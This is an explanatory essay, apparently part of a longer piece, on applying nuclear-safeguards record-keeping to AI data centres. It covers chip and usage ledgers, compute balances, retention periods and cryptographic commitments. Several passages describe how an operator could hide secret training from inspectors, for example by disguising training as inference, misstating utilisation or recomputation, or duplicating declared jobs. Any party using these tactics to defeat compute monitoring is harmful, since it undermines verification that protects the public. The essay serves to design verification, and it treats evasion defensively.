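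He recommended starting with a limited system that governments could expand later, as they did with nuclear safeguards, which at first covered only research reactors. This approach is particularly helpful for usage records, because if the rules become stricter in 2035, inspectors may want to know what a cluster was doing in 2030, and they can find out only if someone kept records at the time.

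## Applying the safeguards rule to a data centre

A data centre that accounted for its AI chips as a nuclear plant accounts for uranium would need two ledgers, one listing the chips and the other listing what they computed. Inspectors can recount the chips at any time, but finished computing leaves nothing physical to count, so a lost usage record may be impossible to replace.

Some agreements would need only the chip ledger. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule limits how much computing power a state may own, inspectors have to verify the state's chips but not how it uses them. Usage records matter for rules on training and deployment.

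### The chip ledger

Suppose a data centre opens in January 2027. At the end of 2028, its books list 10,000 chips, but inspectors find 9,988. Measurement error can't explain the gap, because chips come in whole numbers. The inspectors also know which twelve are missing, because each chip has a serial number. According to Shavit, makers often burn this number into the chip, where inspectors can read it electronically and by eye.

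A data centre is much like a nuclear store of sealed items, where any material unaccounted for (MUF) calls for an investigation. Euratom's rule would also transfer easily. The operator would keep a chip's custody records while the chip is on site and for five years after it leaves. If a chip's delivery note disappears while the chip is still in its rack, staff can reread the serial number and ask the manufacturer when it shipped the chip.

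A serial number read in 2031 shows where a chip is at that time, but not whether it spent half of 2029 in another building. To rule that out, inspectors need evidence recorded in 2029, such as camera footage or a log of everything that passed through the gates. This evidence provides continuity of knowledge, and nobody can recreate it later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests joint monitoring of the entrances, and cameras pointed at the chips to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any.

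The chip ledger also supports the usage ledger, because inspectors can't work out how much computing was possible in March 2027 unless they know how many chips the data centre had that month.

### One month of computing

The compute balance below covers a 30-day month, or 720 hours. All the figures are invented.

| Line of the compute balance | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
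| Declared as work | − 6,500,000 |
| Declared as idle or under repair | − 500,000 |
| Unexplained | 200,000 |

The last line looks like MUF, but the balance has no opening or closing inventory because chip-hours cannot be stored. At a fuel plant, a new physical inventory can show that plutonium unaccounted for last year is still in the building, but counting the chips next year will not show how these 200,000 chip-hours were used.

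The unexplained hours are 2.8 per cent of the total. They could come from 278 chips over the whole month, or from every chip over 20 hours. Some jobs may have crashed before the system wrote their log entries, or chips may have failed days before a technician logged the failure. Somebody may have trained a model in secret. The monthly totals would be the same in each case, so inspectors need records for each chip to tell these explanations apart.

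To see how much computation is at stake, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is 40 per cent of the peak speed that Shavit assumed for an Nvidia H100. The unexplained hours then amount to

200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations,

slightly less than the training of GPT-3 took. If the same gap appears every month, the total grows as follows.

| Months | Unexplained operations | Comparison |
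|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29 times the level at which the draft treaty requires approval of a training run (10²²) |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Above the level at which the draft treaty bans a run (10²⁴) |
| 14 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | About the training of DeepSeek-R1, as estimated by Scher and colleagues |
| 35 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | About the threshold in the EU's AI Act |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Well above that threshold |

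The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates. A copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had this threshold in September 2026, though such copies can lag behind amendments. The Commission can also change the figure, so anyone checking an old training run would need to know which threshold applied at the time.

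The sixty-month total does not show that anyone did a training run of that size. The thresholds apply to the training of one model, while the unexplained hours may be scattered over thousands of small failures. If every chip worked continuously at this speed, the data centre could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, so a developer has little reason to spread one over 35 months.

Still, the total does not rule out a slow run, because a developer can save the model, stop training and continue later. Shavit warned that a developer might report one long run as many short ones, each supposedly starting from where another had finished. He would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short code. That rule would help with declared runs, but inspectors investigating the unexplained hours need records of which chips were working, when, and how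 they were connected.

### How accurate is the balance?

The 6.5 million chip-hours of declared work come from the operator's own log, so inspectors have to check them. Baker and colleagues describe one method, which starts from the number of operations that the declared work needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

*Utilisation* is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Suppose the declared work needed 9.36 × 10²⁴ operations, and a chip's peak speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The balance then depends heavily on the utilisation assumed.

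| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours accounted for | Unexplained chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 6.84 million | − 0.14 million |
| 40% | 6.50 million | 0.20 million |
| 45% | 5.78 million | 0.92 million |
| 50% | 5.20 million | 1.50 million |

If the operator claims 40 per cent but achieves 45 per cent, it can finish the declared work early and use the remaining 720,000 chip-hours for something else. Baker and colleagues would therefore assume a high utilisation. But this assumption makes an honest operator with inefficient software look as if it were hiding something. They suggest helping such operators to improve, which might involve sharing technology with a rival state. Training commonly reaches about 50 per cent, which limits how much help any operator would need.

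Repeated calculations add to the uncertainty. During training, chips often recalculate results instead of storing them, to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that exaggerates how much it recalculates could use the difference for secret work.

The uncertainty in utilisation therefore acts like measurement error in a nuclear balance. If inspectors know utilisation to within 5 per cent (one standard deviation), the error in the declared work is 325,000 chip-hours, more than the 200,000 that are unexplained. Over sixty months the unexplained hours add up to 12 million. That would be nearly five standard deviations if the errors were independent from month to month, but only 0.6 if inspectors used the same wrong utilisation every time. As with cumulative MUF, the totals alone can't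 show whether the errors were independent or repeated. To find out, inspectors would need a speed test, carried out at the time, of those chips on that kind of work.

### What could replace a lost usage record?

Suppose the operator deletes a model's training records but keeps the weights. Inspectors can test what the model can do, and its existence proves that somebody trained it. But the weights carry no reliable date, and they don't show which chips trained the model or how many failed attempts came first. Shavit argued that the training settings and data almost completely determine the weights. Inspectors can therefore check a training history that the developer gives them, but they can't reconstruct that history from the weights.

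If a chip's snapshot hash survives and the developer has kept the exact version of the model, inspectors can use the hash to confirm that the chip held part of that model. They cannot do this for a secret model that nobody shows them. Weights are also easy to copy and move, so even a thorough search of a data centre would not prove that such a model never existed.

Re-running part of a training transcript gives much stronger evidence, but it requires the transcript and suitable hardware. Baker and colleagues note that results can depend on the type of chip. By 2040, inspectors might have the complete transcript of a run from 2027 but no working chips that can repeat it. An operator could avoid this by keeping a few old servers.

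Inference is easier to repeat exactly. The operator has to record the random seeds and which requests the chips processed together, and both sides have to use the same arithmetic and rounding. Training can also be repeated exactly. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure.

However, inspectors can re-run only the work that the operator has declared, so re-runs can't account for the missing 200,000 hours. A re-run also doesn't show how many times the chips did a job. An operator could declare the same job twice and use the second set of hours for something else, so Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for near-duplicates.

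Power readings can help show whether chips were working during the unexplained hours. Suppose a chip draws 0.7 kilowatts when working and 0.1 when idle. The month's consumption should be 4,620 megawatt-hours if the chips were idle for all 200,000 hours and 4,740 if they were working, a difference of only 2.6 per cent. For comparison, Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2 per cent with the time of day, according to Baker and colleagues. One meter for the whole building would probably not be accurate enough, because it would include the cooling system. Separate readings for each server would make the difference much easier to see.

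Power readings are less useful for identifying what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference by slowing it by, say, 20 per cent. They suggest that an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use and network traffic, and later check that the readings still match. If the operator changes its software, the inspector has to read the code again.

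Network records can be used more reliably for a narrower purpose, which is to check whether chips were part of a large training run. Such runs link thousands of chips by fast connections, while a few dozen to a few hundred chips can run a finished model. Scher and Thiergart would divide chips into groups of about 128, with only slow connections outside each group. If cameras and equipment logs show that the connections stayed this way all month, the unexplained hours were probably not part of a large run, whatever the chips were doing. This evidence would be weaker if developers learned to train across slow connections.

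Power and network data are themselves records, so they can replace a lost usage record only if somebody collected and kept them. This is a serious disadvantage compared with nuclear material, which inspectors can measure again. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA commonly responds to an ambiguous result by retaking the physical inventory. For AI, they suggest asking for clarification, sampling more heavily, letting more people examine the declarations and, in extreme cases, switching off the chips. Switching off the chips can stop an ongoing violation, but to check a past month, such as one in 2027, inspectors have only the operator's explanation and whatever records survive.

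### What counts as source data?

The five-year clause covers both ledger entries and the records underlying them, and a rule for data centres would have to specify both. The table shows how the nuclear categories might carry over by analogy, but negotiators would have to write the actual definitions.

| Nuclear safeguards | Chip ledger | Usage ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting record | Serial number, location, dates of arrival and departure | Job, customer, chips used, start and end times |
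| Source data | Delivery note, reading of the serial number | Scheduler log, power readings, training transcript |
| Calibration record | Test of the equipment that reads the chip's identity | Meter calibration, clock checks, speed tests, power readings taken while an inspector read the code |
| Physical inventory | Count of the chips | None |

The calibration records are probably the easiest to overlook. A meter reading of 4,700 megawatt-hours is hard to interpret without knowing the meter's error and how much power an idle chip uses. Clock checks matter because if two servers' clocks differ by an hour, one job could appear to have run twice, or there could appear to be a gap between jobs.

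Incomplete source data can be useless. Shavit points out that with some common training methods, a checkpoint must include both the weights and the internal state of the *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts them. If the developer saves only the weights, inspectors can't properly continue training from that checkpoint, even though the file looks complete.

### When should the five years start?

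Suppose a chip arrives in January 2027 and helps train a model finished in May 2027. The chip leaves in June 2031, and the developer retires the model in December 2033. The earliest date the operator may delete the final training records depends on which event starts the retention period.

| Start of the five years | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|
| Creation of the record | May 2032 |
| Departure of the chip | June 2036 |
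| Retirement of the model | December 2038 |

If the retention period starts when the operator creates the record, everyone can work out the date, and the rule covers all computing, including failed jobs and idle time. But the operator may delete the training records while the model is still in use. As at a fuel plant, it may also start deleting the oldest evidence as soon as the sixty-month total is complete, on 1 January 2032.

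Starting the retention period when a chip leaves the data centre works well for custody records, but the reason for doing so is weaker for usage records. Inspectors can compare uranium with its old records while it is still in a plant, but they cannot check what a chip computed four years earlier by examining it in its rack. A large run also uses thousands of chips that leave at different times, so the period would have to start when the last one leaves. An operator could shorten the period by selling its chips early.

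Evidence may also be lost when a chip leaves the data centre. If the chip stores snapshot hashes in its own memory, somebody would have to copy and verify them before the operator sells or destroys it.

The model's retirement is a more natural starting event for training records, because people may ask how a model was trained for as long as anyone uses it. But it can be hard to decide when a model has been retired. A company may stop selling a model but continue using it internally, or train a successor on its output. If the company has published the weights, other people can keep using them indefinitely, and the five-year retention period might never begin. Euratom's rule has the same problem with a geological repository.

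A rule based only on a model's retirement would also leave out records that belong to no model, such as repair logs and records of weather simulations and failed training runs. The operator could keep everything about its declared models and delete the rest of the month's records. Inspectors could no longer calculate the compute balance, and they would lose the evidence about the unexplained hours first.

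### What would a longer period cost?

With an hourly entry of 100 bytes for each chip, the usage ledger would take up 0.7 gigabytes a month, or 43 gigabytes over five years. Power readings for every chip every second, at 8 bytes each, would take up about 12 terabytes over the same period, which would fit on a few ordinary drives.

Training transcripts are much larger. If a run of 10²⁵ operations produced 1,000 checkpoints of 5 terabytes each, the drives for one copy would cost $225,000 at the prices Baker and colleagues used ($90 for a 2-terabyte drive and $2 for a chip-hour). That is 1.6 per cent of the roughly $14 million the computing would cost. Staff, security, electricity and replacement drives would add to this. Shavit thought developers would find an overhead of 1 per cent much easier to accept than 20 per cent, so keeping one copy for some years looks affordable, though keeping every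 transcript forever would be harder to justify.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost to keeping records of inference. Baker and colleagues estimated that storing users' data for a month would add on the order of 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. At the same prices, storing it for five years would add only about 1 per cent if the operator bought new drives every year. But the data may include medical questions or government secrets, and some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data kept.

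Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a storage period of perhaps days, especially if inspectors find no discrepancies. Large customers could keep their own logs, and small ones could be exempt. Inspectors could also choose a random sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the data, and ask the operator to keep only the matching data. Keeping a small sample for five years might be acceptable even if keeping a complete archive would not be. But if the operator learns which requests are in the sample while still processing them, it could treat those requests differently.

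### Who should hold the copies?

The operator has the most detailed records and, if it has broken the rules, the strongest reason to destroy or alter them. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by holding a *cryptographic commitment* to each record, such as its hash. Suppose the operator sends the inspectorate the hash of its January 2027 ledger on 5 February 2027. In 2031 it produces the ledger, and the inspectors calculate the hash again. If the hashes match, they can be confident that nobody has altered the file since that date.

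The match doesn't show that the ledger was accurate or complete. If a clerk entered secret training as weather modelling in January, or the operator left a job out before calculating the hash, the hash would still match.

The date of the commitment is reliable only if someone other than the operator recorded it. If an entry is short, the operator should add a long random number before calculating the hash, because an outsider could otherwise work out the contents by hashing likely entries until one matches. The operator has to keep that number for as long as it keeps the record.

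Inspectors need other evidence to check that the ledger is true and complete. The compute balance helps because a job missing from the ledger leaves unexplained hours, unless the operator records those hours as other jobs or idle time. If commitments were due by a fixed date each month, inspectors would notice a missing month at once. They can then check some of the entries using re-runs and power readings.

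Commitments are more useful if the operator also keeps the files after the first inspection. The developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the inspectors will use, and Shavit suggested that inspectors keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. Baker and colleagues add that operators could store programs securely until better tests exist. A developer that fooled the inspectors in 2027 would then still risk being caught by the methods available in 2032.

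Many developers rent their chips, so the data centre has records of the chip-hours it sold and the developer has records of what it computed. If the data centre bills a developer for 1 million chip-hours and the developer's records account for only 900,000, inspectors have the equivalent of a shipper/receiver difference. Chip-hours are the industry's standard billing unit, so both sides should already have the figures. A retention rule should bind both, because otherwise a developer that closes down may leave inspectors with only the data centre's invoices. The comparison is much weaker if one company owns both businesses or one government controls them.

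A copy held elsewhere would protect against deliberate deletion, but an operator that encrypts the copy and holds the only key could still make it unreadable by destroying the key. The state and the inspectorate could each hold part of a spare key, so that they could open the copy only together. But a state that wanted the record to disappear could refuse to supply its part.

Every extra copy of a checkpoint also gives thieves another opportunity to steal a working copy of a valuable model. A national authority could reasonably hold the usage ledger and power readings, which are small and reveal much less. The developer could keep the checkpoints in two secure locations and give the inspectorate only their hashes.
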